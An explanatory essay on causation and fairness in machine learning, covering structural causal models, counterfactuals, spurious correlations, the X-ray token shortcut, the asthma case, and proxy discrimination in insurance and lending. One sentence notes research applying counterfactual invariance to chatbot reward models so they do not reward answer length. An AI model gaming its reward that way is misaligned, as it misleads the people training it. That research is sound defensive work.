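# Spurious correlation, causation and counterfactuals in fair machine learning decisions

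## Correlation, causation and structural causal models

Banks, employers and hospitals use machine learning models to predict whether a borrower will repay, whether an applicant will do well in a job, or how much care a patient will need. These models rely on patterns in past records. Some patterns come from a cause producing its effect and some do not, and a person can lose a loan or a job because of either kind. Research on fairness in machine learning tries to work out when that wrongs the person and what anyone could do about it. Much of this research uses the theory of causal models, which gives exact meanings to phrases like "because of her sex" and "if he had earned more".

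### Supervised prediction

The usual way to build such a model is supervised learning. A developer collects cases whose outcome the lender already knows, for instance 10,000 old loans with a record of which borrowers defaulted. The outcome is the target, written Y, and the inputs (income, age, postcode and so on) are the features, written X. A learning algorithm then searches a large family of functions for one, f, whose predictions Ŷ = f(X) come close to the recorded outcomes. "Close" has a standard meaning, which Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, write as an average over the n cases:

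(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + loss(f(x₂), y₂) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The loss measures how bad each prediction is. In the simplest version, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the share of mistakes. Choosing the function with the smallest average loss is called empirical risk minimisation. *Adaptive-CaRe* (2026), a paper on robust outcome prediction, still uses this average and adds a regularisation term, a penalty that usually discourages needlessly complicated functions.

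The formula takes no account of why a feature predicts the outcome. If postcode lowers the average loss, the algorithm will give it weight, whether living in a place makes people default, poorer people happen to live there, or the bank kept its records oddly. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) points out that this way of training treats any two predictors as interchangeable if they behave identically on the cases that the data can contain. Suppose that in the bank's records everyone with a permanent contract has a company car and nobody else does. A rule based on the contract and a rule based on the car then get the same score, and the data give no reason to prefer one of them.

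Correlation is often enough for pure prediction. Hardt and Recht give the example of the astronomer Edmund Halley, who in 1693 drew up a table of how many people of each age were alive in the town of Breslau. It listed about 1,000 under the age of one, 855 between one and two, and so on. Halley could use it to work out the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, and so what a life annuity ought to cost, without knowing what people in Breslau died of. Hardt and Recht write that prediction "requires no physics". But the table would have been of very little use to a town council that wanted its citizens to live longer, because it didn't show what they died of.

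### How two things come to correlate

In the broad sense, two variables correlate when a change in one tends to accompany a change in the other. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use "correlation" for any such relationship, linear or not, and distinguish this from the narrower sense of a particular measure of strength, such as Pearson's coefficient. The broad sense is the useful one for machine learning because a model can exploit a curve or a threshold just as well as a straight line.

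Causation requires a different test from correlation. Scientists and philosophers still disagree about what causality is, but a popular view, which most work on fairness adopts, understands it in terms of intervention. On this view, X is a cause of Y if changing X by some outside means, while everything else runs as it normally would, changes Y.

The correlation between the tidal range and the brightness of the night fails this test. The moon's phase affects both, but neither affects the other, so floodlighting a beach will not change the tide. The moon's phase is a confounder, a common cause of two variables. Statisticians call such a correlation spurious, though machine learning researchers also use that word in several other ways. The correlation is still stable, and Bell and Wang remark that a model could predict the tides reasonably well from the light.

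A light switch and a bulb, by contrast, correlate because flipping the switch closes a circuit, which lights the bulb. This correlation passes the test, because flipping the switch changes the bulb. The circuit is a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another. The example comes from *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016), which also illustrates the third and least intuitive arrangement with a college that gives scholarships to students with unusual musical talent and to students with very high grades. Even if talent and grades are unrelated among young people at large, they will be related among scholarship holders, because a holder who cannot play an instrument must have qualified on grades. The scholarship is a collider, a common effect of two variables, and looking only at cases with one value of a collider can make its causes correlate.

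Two fair coins are tossed, and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. Over all tosses, the first coin lands heads half the time, whatever the second one does. Among the tosses where the bell rang, three results are equally likely (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads), so the first coin is heads with probability 2/3. That probability falls to 1/2 if the second coin was heads and rises to 1 if it was tails. Neither coin affects the other, so the correlation comes entirely from excluding the tosses where the bell didn't ring.

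People who assemble training data often select it by a variable that two others both affect, usually without noticing. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, imagine a hiring model whose developers get most of their data from labour union records. Political belief and having been hired both affect who becomes active in a union, so the two will correlate within the records even if no employer ever took belief into account.

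Holding the middle variable fixed removes the correlation in the moon and circuit examples, but creates it in the scholarship example. Tide and brightness are not correlated among nights with the same phase of the moon. Similarly, if we already know the circuit is closed, the position of the switch tells us nothing more about the bulb.

A confounder and a mediator produce the same pattern of correlations in data. In both cases, all three variables correlate, but holding the confounder or mediator constant removes the correlation between the other two. Pearl and colleagues explain that no statistical test on observational data alone can distinguish causal explanations that match in this way, however many records there are. People distinguish them using what they already know about the variables. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) states the general rule that "behind every causal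 conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" which observational data cannot test.

### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph is a way of writing such assumptions down. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another when the first directly affects the second. The examples above look like this:

- tidal range ← phase of the moon → brightness of the night
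- switch → circuit → bulb
- musical talent → scholarship ← grades

Omitting an arrow from a causal graph is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out any direct effect, whereas drawing an arrow only allows for an effect, which may be large or tiny.

A structural causal model gives each observable variable an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and from unobserved background factors, written U. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines the model as a triple (U, V, F), where U is the set of background factors, V is the set of observable variables, and F is a set of functions, one for each observable variable. Much of the fairness literature uses the same notation. Once every background factor has a value, the equations determine everything else, so a particular setting of U can represent a particular person.

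These equations work like assignments in a computer program, not like ordinary algebra. If a disease causes a symptom, we might write symptom = β × disease + U. Algebra lets us rearrange this as disease = (symptom − U)/β, which could be misread as meaning that treating the symptom would cure the disease. The geneticist Sewall Wright dealt with this problem in the 1920s by drawing arrows alongside the equations to show the direction of influence. Pearl insists that the U terms are part of physical reality, such as genes or social conditions, and not just the leftover errors of a fitted curve. They may well correlate with one another.

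An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. This removes every arrow into X from the graph. The distribution of Y if everyone were given X = x, written P(Y | do(X = x)), is easy to confuse with P(Y | X = x), the distribution of Y among people who happen to have X = x.

The two can point in opposite directions, as they do in an example from the textbook with 700 patients, of whom half took a drug. Of those who took it 78% recovered, against 83% of those who did not, so the drug looks harmful. Yet it looks helpful among the men (93% recovered with it, 87% without) and also among the women (73% with, 69% without). The explanation is that women were less likely to recover whether or not they took the drug, and they made up three quarters of those who took it. Sex is a confounder here. To find what would happen if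 everyone took the drug, Pearl and colleagues work out the recovery rate for each sex and weight it by that sex's share of all the patients, 51% men and 49% women:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49 ≈ 0.83

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49 ≈ 0.78

So the drug raises recovery by about five points, although the people who took it recovered about five points less often. This conclusion depends on the graph being right. If the variable had been blood pressure measured after the treatment, which the drug affects, splitting the patients by it would have been a mistake, because it would have removed part of the drug's effect.

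Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed this framework in the 1990s, and most work on causal fairness uses Pearl's version. The economist Trygve Haavelmo had already simulated interventions by altering equations in 1943, and Strotz and Wold proposed in 1960 deleting the equation for the variable being intervened on. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2026) lists three major frameworks for reasoning about causes: potential outcomes, structural equation models and directed acyclic graphs (causal graphs with no loops). Pearl's theory combines elements of all three.

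### Three questions about one exam

Suppose that a student's exam score follows the equation

Score = 50 + 5 × Hours + U

where Hours is the time spent studying, and U is everything else that matters, such as sleep, earlier knowledge and luck on the day. Let U average 0 over the whole class. Suppose also that keen students both study longer and bring more to the exam, so that among those who studied for 6 hours U averages 3. It is then possible to ask three different things about studying for 6 hours, and each has its own answer.

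Pearl (2018) uses "seeing" for the level of questions about which things are associated. The students who studied for 6 hours scored 50 + 30 + 3 = 83 on average, so 83 is the right prediction for a student if we know only that they studied for 6 hours. A supervised model trained on the class's records would estimate this average.

Suppose a head teacher is considering making everyone study for 6 hours. The intervention do(Hours = 6) changes the hours but leaves U unchanged, so the class would average 50 + 30 + 0 = 80. Using the 83 from the records as the prediction would overestimate the average by three points, all due to keenness.

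The remaining question is about one person. A student studied for 4 hours and scored 75. What would she have scored if she had studied for 6? Pearl's method for questions like this takes three steps, which the textbook calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the background factors from what happened. Since 75 = 50 + 5 × 4 + U, her U is 5.
2. Change the variable. Whatever led her to study for 4 hours, replace it with Hours = 6.
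3. Recompute, keeping her own U. Her score would have been 50 + 5 × 6 + 5 = 85.

The result is a structural counterfactual. It differs from the 80 because it uses what can be inferred about her from her actual result. The do() notation cannot express it. Pearl and colleagues show why with a driver who took a slow city street home, needed an hour, and wonders how long the freeway would have taken. The hour is relevant because it may be a sign of heavy traffic everywhere that evening. But it is a time on the street, and the question is about a time on the freeway, so the calculation needs two symbols for driving time, and do() provides only one. The usual solution is a subscript, as in Score₆(u), which stands for the score that the person with background factors u would have had with 6 hours of study.

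In a model with more variables, the recomputing has to follow the arrows. The same textbook has a student named Joe, whose after-school help affects his score directly and also through the homework he does. All the quantities are in standard deviations above the average:

Homework = 0.5 × Help + U₁

Score = 0.7 × Help + 0.4 × Homework + U₂

Joe's values are 0.5 for help, 1 for homework and 1.5 for his score, so both of his background factors are 0.75. If his homework had been 2, his score would have been 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9. His help stays at 0.5 because homework does not cause help. If only his help had been changed, to 1.5, his homework would have risen to 1.5 and his score to 1.05 + 0.6 + 0.75 = 2.4. Leaving his homework at 1 would have given a score of 2.2, but that assumes his homework does not respond to help.

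The evidence is often not enough to determine a single value of U. The first step then gives a probability for each possible value, and the counterfactual result is also a probability.

Someone who can answer a question about interventions can also answer the matching question about associations, but not the reverse. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that data from one level almost always leave questions at higher levels undetermined. Records of past loans therefore do not settle what would happen if the bank or the borrower acted differently, and even a perfect experiment on the whole class would not settle what the student with 75 would have scored had she studied more. The answer of 85 depends on the equation, in which an hour of study adds 5 points for everyone. If an hour helped weaker students more, the same facts would give a different number, and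 we cannot check which is right because we cannot observe the same student's week under both amounts of study.

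## What makes a correlation spurious

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other. Confounding, selection and chance can each produce one. A bank that tests 200 features unrelated to loan default at the usual 5% significance level should expect about ten to look like predictors. Chance correlations tend to vanish in a fresh sample, but more data will not remove a correlation due to a confounder.

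Machine learning researchers often use "spurious" in a different sense from the statistical one, though *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, keeps the statistical meaning. *UNMASK* (2026), which is about text classifiers, calls any attribute spuriously correlated with the target if knowing the attribute changes the target's probability. Suppose half of all book reviews are negative, but 90% of those containing the word "boring" are. Then "boring" counts as spurious, and so does nearly every other word that a sensible reader would rely on. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies the term to features that predict a concept without being causally necessary for it. That would also cover "boring", since a reviewer can review a book negatively without using the word.

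In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) use the example "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". They treat "boring" as causal because it determines how a person would label the sentence, and "free" as spurious because it merely appears often in negative reviews of Kindle books.

Another proposal, from Gardner et al. (2021), is that every correlation between a single word and the target is spurious, because meaning depends on how words combine. Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that almost every word will correlate with the target to some degree, so someone who knows the subject must identify the correlations that could cause harm.

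### Four grounds for objecting to a correlation

Bell and Wang tried to find out what researchers have in mind when they complain of spurious correlations. They searched a database of papers for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", which gave 713 results. From these they drew 200 at random, kept the 49 that were relevant and of reasonable quality, and added 16 that the literature cites often. Both of them read all 65 and settled on four grounds for objecting to a correlation. They then went through the other 513 papers with the same scheme and kept 222, for a total of 287:

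- **Generalisability** (126 papers, 44%): the correlation doesn't hold in new data.
- **Relevance** (104 papers, 36%): the feature has nothing to do with the task.
- **Harmfulness** (80 papers, 28%): using the correlation hurts people, for instance by reinforcing a stereotype.
- **Human-likeness** (53 papers, 18%): a person doing the same task wouldn't use the feature.

A paper can have more than one ground for calling a correlation spurious. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on causality. The percentages are rough because Bell and Wang had to interpret the vague reasons given in many papers, but the causal definition is clearly uncommon.

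Each of these grounds depends on a choice by the developer. No correlation holds in all possible data, so the developer has to decide in which settings the model must work. Relevance depends on the task. Bell and Wang describe a photograph from a well-known image collection in which an angler holds up a tench. The angler is irrelevant only because the collection has a label for the fish and none for the person. Using human vision as the standard also involves a choice, because human vision varies between cultures and developers of medical software often hope to do better than humans.

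It is also hard to define spurious correlations by the harm they cause. In a popular collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the blond people are women, and models trained to recognise blond hair tend to use gender. Researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a protected attribute, though the harm is probably slight. Online abuse does target minority groups, so mentions of those groups are a stable predictor of abuse, but a filter that relies on them will remove many innocent posts.

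### The metal token on the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from American hospitals. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network's score is the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from both sites scored 0.931 on new patients from those sites and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

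Ranking the X-rays by hospital, without looking at them, scored 0.861 on the combined test. The network scored 0.931 on that test but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so much of its combined score must have come from telling the two hospitals apart. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in a way that differs between hospitals.

The heatmaps that highlight this token come from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital and which was right for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Bell and Wang describe the pneumonia model as having learned to detect the token. The idea that it used the same sort of clue is an inference, but one with good experimental support. When the researchers selected data so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, a network scored 0.739 on those hospitals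 and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Cropping out the token wouldn't have helped much, because most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The correlation between the token and the pneumonia label is spurious in the statistical sense because the hospital influences both. Moving the token would not give anyone pneumonia. Bell and Wang ask which of their four grounds explains what is wrong with the correlation, but none of them provides a simple answer.

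The token is irrelevant to the state of a patient's lungs, but it was highly relevant to the training task of predicting labels in the pooled records. Its correlation with those labels holds for new patients at the same two hospitals but not for patients in Indiana. No radiologist would diagnose pneumonia from a token, but a doctor might reason that an inpatient too ill to travel to the X-ray department is more likely to have pneumonia than a walk-in patient, and most of the Mount Sinai images came from such inpatients. Relying on the token could cause harm if doctors act on the score, because a patient with pneumonia at a hospital where the disease is rare could get too low a score and go untreated.

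### Counterfactual invariance

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) offers a formal alternative. It starts from the informal idea that a spurious correlation is a model's dependence on some aspect of the input that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. Spuriousness then depends on the model and the analyst's purpose, whereas the statistical definition doesn't involve a model. Developers often check for such dependence by changing that aspect of the input and running the model again. For example, a model's estimate of how much a reviewer enjoyed dinner shouldn't change when "tasty Mexican food" is replaced with "tasty Indian food".

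Let Z be the aspect that shouldn't matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had been z. Counterfactual invariance to Z requires a predictor f to give the same output for every such version of the input:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

X(z) is a structural counterfactual, so it includes knock-on effects. If a reviewer would have written a longer, more detailed review had they been enthusiastic, X(z) includes that extra length and detail. Swapping a few adjectives in the original review therefore only approximates X(z).

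The definition leaves the choice of Z to the analyst. For instance, *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to the models that score a chatbot's answers during training, and uses answer length as Z.

Training a model to be invariant is difficult because nobody has both versions of each review. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for a sign of invariance in ordinary data, which is a particular lack of correlation between the predictions and Z. The correlation that should be absent depends on whether the features cause the target or the target causes the features.

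### Causal and anti-causal prediction

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls prediction causal when it goes from cause to effect and anti-causal when it goes from effect to cause. Recognising handwritten digits is anti-causal because the writer's intention to write a 7, for example, produces the image. Predicting whether readers will vote a review helpful is causal because they vote after reading it. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) shows that the direction can depend on how researchers gathered the data. The text causes the label when annotators label existing sentences, but the label causes the text when they receive a label and write a sentence to fit it.

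Suppose a model predicts from a film review whether the reviewer liked the film, and Z is the genre. The opinion shapes the text, so the prediction task is anti-causal. Reviewers liked 80 out of 100 romantic comedies and 40 out of 100 horror films. A model that ignores genre and judges 90% of reviews correctly, whatever the genre or opinion, will predict "liked" for 74 of the comedies (72 correctly and 2 wrongly) and 42 of the horror films (36 correctly and 6 wrongly).

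The predictions correlate with genre even though genre has no influence on them. The correlation disappears among reviewers who liked the film (90% get the prediction "liked" in both genres) and among those who didn't (10% in both). So the developer should check that predictions don't correlate with Z among cases with the same value of Y. Forcing the model to predict "liked" equally often for both genres would push it to score the same words less favourably in a comedy review, making its predictions depend on genre.

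Predicting helpful votes, with the reviewer's tone as Z, needs a different check. Suppose people who review books are more cheerful than people who review clothes, and readers of book reviews give more helpful votes. Product type then confounds tone and votes. An invariant model uses only the parts of the text that tone doesn't affect, perhaps the clarity of the writing, and its predictions should not correlate with tone at all. Checking this among reviews with the same number of votes would be a mistake, because votes are a collider. Clarity and product type both affect votes, so holding votes fixed makes clarity correlate with tone.

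If selection produced the correlation between tone and votes, the check among cases with the same Y can again be the right one, but only if the correlation is what Veitch and colleagues call purely spurious. This means that once we know Z, only the part of the input that Z doesn't affect helps predict Y.

Veitch and colleagues apply a check in training by adding a penalty to the average loss. The penalty grows with the difference between predictions for different values of Z, either overall or among cases with the same Y. They tested both versions on Amazon reviews. In one anti-causal experiment, they altered common words such as "the" according to a random Z, so they could construct the exact counterfactual text. Switching Z changed 1.4% of the predicted labels under the penalty that matched the causal structure. The best result under the other penalty was 2.8%, with a large loss of accuracy.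 In a second anti-causal experiment, with real differences in sentiment, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

Fawkes and Evans (2023) point out in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that a model can pass the check and still be far from invariant. Suppose a model predicts "liked" for half the comedies and half the horror films. Changing the genre might alter none of its predictions, or it might reverse all of them, half in each direction. The data would look the same either way, and Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of such checks can bound the share of predictions that would change. Veitch and colleagues accept that their condition is necessary but not sufficient, so they also altered the texts and reran the models. This kind of test is more convincing, but it covers only alterations that someone knows how to make.

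Fawkes and Evans also prove that if Z affects every feature, then in almost all models with discrete variables the only invariant predictor is one that gives everybody the same prediction.

Invariance is sometimes the wrong goal. In another experiment by Veitch and colleagues, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and Z is the presence of a negation such as "not". Annotators had used negations so often when writing contradictions that a model could do well by looking for them. But removing "not" from "The shop is not open" changes the meaning and often the right answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, which the target depends on, are more common in language tasks than purely spurious ones.

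### Symptoms, stable correlations and asthma

Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure, so high blood pressure predicts diabetes even if it doesn't cause it. This correlation isn't spurious by the statistical definition, because one variable causes the other. A developer who used only causes of the target as features would have to leave out blood pressure, and would probably lose accuracy. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models on 16 tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. Models with all available features beat models with only causal features on every task, including on data from new domains, such as other groups of people. Adding effects of the target to the causal features also helped.

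Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many features classed as causal were among the least stable across domains, while many non-causal ones hardly shifted. They suspect that some features were misclassified or that confounders went unmeasured. In their own simulation, causal features did better once the influence of the other features was reversed between training and testing. Nastl and Hardt dispute how often the theory's assumptions hold in practice, not the theory itself. For ordinary tables of data about people, their evidence seems a good reason not to discard a feature just because it isn't a cause.

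Predictions based on an effect of the target can still be wrong in a new place, even if the target produces that effect in the same way there. Suppose 80% of people with a disease have a certain symptom and 10% of people without it do, in both places. If 10% of the population has the disease, the chance that someone with the symptom has it is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. If only 1% has the disease, the chance is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.099), or about 7%.

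Correlations due to a common cause can be stable, as with the tide and the brightness of the night. Zech and colleagues give a medical example that is harder to judge. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to travel to the X-ray department, and those patients may be more likely to have pneumonia. If general frailty explains both the use of the scanner and the pneumonia, the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet it could hold in hospitals everywhere. Zech and colleagues still doubt that a model using it would be of much clinical use, since the doctor already knows which patients are too ill to travel.

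The asthma case is the hardest of these for all the definitions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Its model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Researchers in the mid-1990s had found the same pattern and decided against using their most accurate model, a neural network, because they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind it had learned.

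If that is right, the correlation is not spurious in the statistical sense. Asthma led to intensive care, which led to survival, so intensive care is a mediator. The pattern would also generalise to any hospital with the same practice. But suppose 8% of asthmatics die with intensive care, 25% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die under their usual care (these figures are invented). A prediction of 8% is correct for the records and disastrous as a reason to send an asthmatic home, because sending them home removes the treatment that made it correct. The hospital needs a different quantity:

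P(death | asthma, do(treatment at home))

Making the model invariant to asthma would not fix this, since asthmatics need a higher predicted risk than other patients. Caruana and colleagues built their model as a sum of separate terms, most of them for single features, so an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it to raise the predicted risk. With these numbers, redrawing the term is much better than deleting it. The researchers suspect that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also appear to lower the risk, may need the same treatment.

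### The definition that questions of fairness need

Suppose an employer has spent years promoting men ahead of equally good women, and then trains a model on its records to predict who will be promoted. Sex is a real cause of promotion in those records, so the correlation is not spurious in the statistical sense. It will generalise for as long as the same managers are in charge, and it is human-like, since the managers used it too. Under any of these three definitions, a rule against spurious correlations would allow the model to use this one. The obvious objection is that the correlation is harmful, but a definition based on harm needs an account of which harms count.

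"Spurious" is therefore best reserved for the statistical sense, in which it describes a causal graph and does not settle whether relying on a correlation wrongs anyone. The requirement that a characteristic make no difference to a decision is separate, and counterfactual invariance expresses it precisely, once someone has chosen the characteristic. Veitch and colleagues note that when that characteristic, Z, is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had the attribute been different.

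The target also has to be stated explicitly. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) imagine a model that predicts reoffending where race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime, but not whether a person commits one. Race is then a cause of the recorded target, but not of the crime itself. Likewise, the employer's records show that sex affected who was promoted, but this isn't evidence that sex affects who would do the senior job well.

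## How non-causal variables enter a decision

A model can treat people differently because of a characteristic that has no effect on what the decision-maker cares about. This happens in three main ways. A feature can act as a proxy that carries information about a protected attribute such as race. The model can learn a shortcut, relying on something that predicts the target in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Or the developer can choose a substitute target, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of how ill the patient is. These often occur together, but a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another.

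### The red-car insurer

A model can be unfair even when race or sex is withheld from it. Withholding the attribute is the simplest way to try to prevent discrimination, and researchers call it fairness through unawareness. Any model that doesn't explicitly use the attribute meets this definition. Kusner and colleagues use a story about car insurance to explain how such a model can be unfair.

An insurer wants to predict each driver's accident risk. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. The insurer can see the car but can't measure aggression. Members of one racial group buy red cars more often than other people do, although they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The causal graph is:

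race → red car ← aggression → accidents

To put numbers on this, let aggression, U, have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, with half the drivers in each category and no relation between A and U. To keep the sums simple, treat the redness of the car as a quantity X that can take any value, and let Y be the accident risk:

X = U + A

Y = U

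The average risk is 0 in both groups. Suppose the insurer fits a straight line to predict Y from X alone. The standard method, least squares, sets the slope to the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 1, because X and Y share only U. The variance of X is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, since a variable that is 0 or 1 with equal chance has a variance of 0.25. The slope is therefore 1/1.25 = 0.8. The line passes through the averages of X and Y, which are 0.5 and 0:

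Ŷ = 0.8 × (X − 0.5)

Drivers with A = 0 have an average X of 0, so their average prediction is −0.4. Drivers with A = 1 have an average X of 1, so their average prediction is 0.4. Because of this 0.8 gap, the insurer would charge the second group more, even though the two groups are equally safe and the model never had access to anyone's race.

If the insurer predicts from both X and A, least squares finds

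Ŷ = X − A

which is equal to U. The gap disappears, and the average squared error falls from 0.2 to 0. Real data would be noisier, but Kusner and colleagues show that in any linear model with this graph, predicting from X and A amounts to predicting from U. Withholding race therefore created an unfairness that the insurer would otherwise have avoided.

Race improves the predictions, even though it has nothing to do with accidents, because car colour is a collider, a common effect of race and aggression. Among drivers with equally red cars, those with A = 1 are less aggressive on average, because their group's taste for red already explains part of the redness. If two drivers both have X = 1, the one with A = 0 must have an aggression of 1, and the one with A = 1 must have an aggression of 0. The model without race predicts 0.4 for both, which is too low for the first driver and too high for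 the second.

If the first driver had belonged to the other group, their aggression would still have been 1, but X would have been 2. The model without race would then have predicted 1.2 instead of 0.4. The model with race predicts 1 either way, so it satisfies counterfactual fairness.

A stronger link between race and the proxy doesn't always make the gap larger. If X = U + kA, the gap between the groups' average predictions is k/(1 + k²/4). The gap is 0.8 when k is 1, rises to 1 when k is 2, and falls to 0.8 when k is 4 and to less than 0.4 when k is 10. If car colour depended almost entirely on race, the insurer could learn very little about aggression from it, so the model would give it little weight. The most harmful proxies are informative about both the protected attribute and the target.

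### When the records themselves discriminate

Including race helped the insurer because race had no effect on the recorded accidents. It would not help in an example from Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*. A bank's clerks set the interest rate on loans by looking at the applicant's salary and also, illegally, at their race:

rate = base − salary − race

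Here "race" is a number that is positive for White applicants and negative for others, so White applicants pay less. The wealth of the applicant's postcode had no influence on the clerks, but it correlates with race. A model that has race as a feature will learn the clerks' formula, discrimination included. A model without it will learn this instead, where r is the correlation between postcode and race:

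rate = base − salary − r × postcode

The postcode has gained an influence it never had in the bank's decisions, only because the developer deleted race. Grabowicz and colleagues compare this to redlining, in which banks refused loans to people from certain racial groups based on where they lived.

Suppose race is coded +1 for White applicants and −1 for non-White applicants, the two groups are equally large, the postcode variable also has a standard deviation of 1, and r is 0.7. The clerks charged non-White applicants 2 units more than White applicants with the same salary. The average postcode score is 0.7 for White applicants and −0.7 for non-White applicants, so the new model charges non-White applicants 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98 units more on average, and about half of the discrimination remains. It also affects different people, since a non-White applicant from a rich area now gets a discount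 and a White applicant from a poor area pays extra.

Grabowicz and colleagues propose removing the influence of race while preserving the influence that the other features had when race was present. For the bank, this gives

rate = base − salary

which is exactly what a clerk who didn't discriminate would have charged. But it does badly for the red-car insurer. The full model there was X − A, so keeping the weight of 1 on X and replacing A with a constant makes the gap 1, which is even larger than the 0.8 from ignoring race altogether. Grabowicz and colleagues do allow a developer to remove the effect of race from a feature first, if that effect is itself unfair, and this would solve the insurer's problem. The trouble is that there seems to be nothing unfair about a group's liking for red cars. What is unfair is charging them for it.

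So a developer has to know whether the protected attribute affected the recorded outcome before deciding what to do with the attribute. The insurer's and the bank's data might both show a gap between groups, but the right response to each is different.

### Finding proxies, and the law against using race

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, a 2026 paper, describes two ways to look for proxies. The more informative one is to fit a model without the protected attribute, then add the attribute and see whether the weight on a feature changes. Adding it moves the weight on postcode from −0.7 to 0 in the bank's model, and the weight on car colour from 0.8 to 1 in the insurer's model.

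Both shifts are evidence of a proxy, but the bank and the insurer should respond differently. Postcode was only a stand-in for race, so the bank loses no legitimate information by dropping it. Car colour contains real information about aggression, which race was obscuring. If the insurer dropped car colour, it would have to charge careful and aggressive drivers the same.

The other method is to train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features. If its predictions are accurate, those features could substitute for the attribute. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* notes that this result is weaker, because it shows that proxy discrimination is possible but not how much of it occurs in a particular pricing model.

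A person's group quickly becomes easier to infer as the number of features grows. Suppose two groups are the same size and a feature has a bell-shaped distribution in each, with averages half a standard deviation apart. Someone guessing a person's group from this feature would be right about 60% of the time. With 16 such features, unrelated to each other within each group, they would be right 84% of the time, and with 50 features 96%, though none of the 50 would look suspicious alone. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes pricing models as effectively reconstructing the forbidden attribute from neutral features. Deleting a few obvious proxies, such as postcode, is therefore unlikely to prevent this.

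Using the attribute openly may be illegal, even where it would help. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, built a risk model that included race and gender. The model's estimates matched the actual default rate in every group. According to the audit, using the model would probably have reduced the differences in the lender's profit from each group, but American fair lending law forbids lenders from using these characteristics in their decisions. The audit points out that legislators wrote the law when the main danger was a prejudiced loan officer, and that a model without access to race and gender may now contribute to unfair lending if it systematically misjudges the risk of some groups.

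This is the red-car problem in a real business. The insurer's fair and accurate model gives two owners of identical cars different premiums because of their race. Many people would call that discrimination, and I suspect few of them would change their minds if shown a regression.

### Shortcuts in medical images

A developer can at least delete the race column from a table of data, but an X-ray contains information about race that can't be removed this way. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reviews evidence that neural networks can infer a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, even when doctors can't. The signal is spread over the whole image, and some of it comes from technical choices such as the position in which the technician took the X-ray.

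*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three radiologists with a model that had learned from X-rays and their written reports, without any labels for race. When one patient in a pair was Black and the other was not, the model's internal features could be used to identify the Black patient 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The radiologists did only slightly better than guessing. On a separate set of 666 X-rays, the model was about as good as radiologists at detecting disease, but its rate of missed disease varied much more between demographic groups than theirs did.

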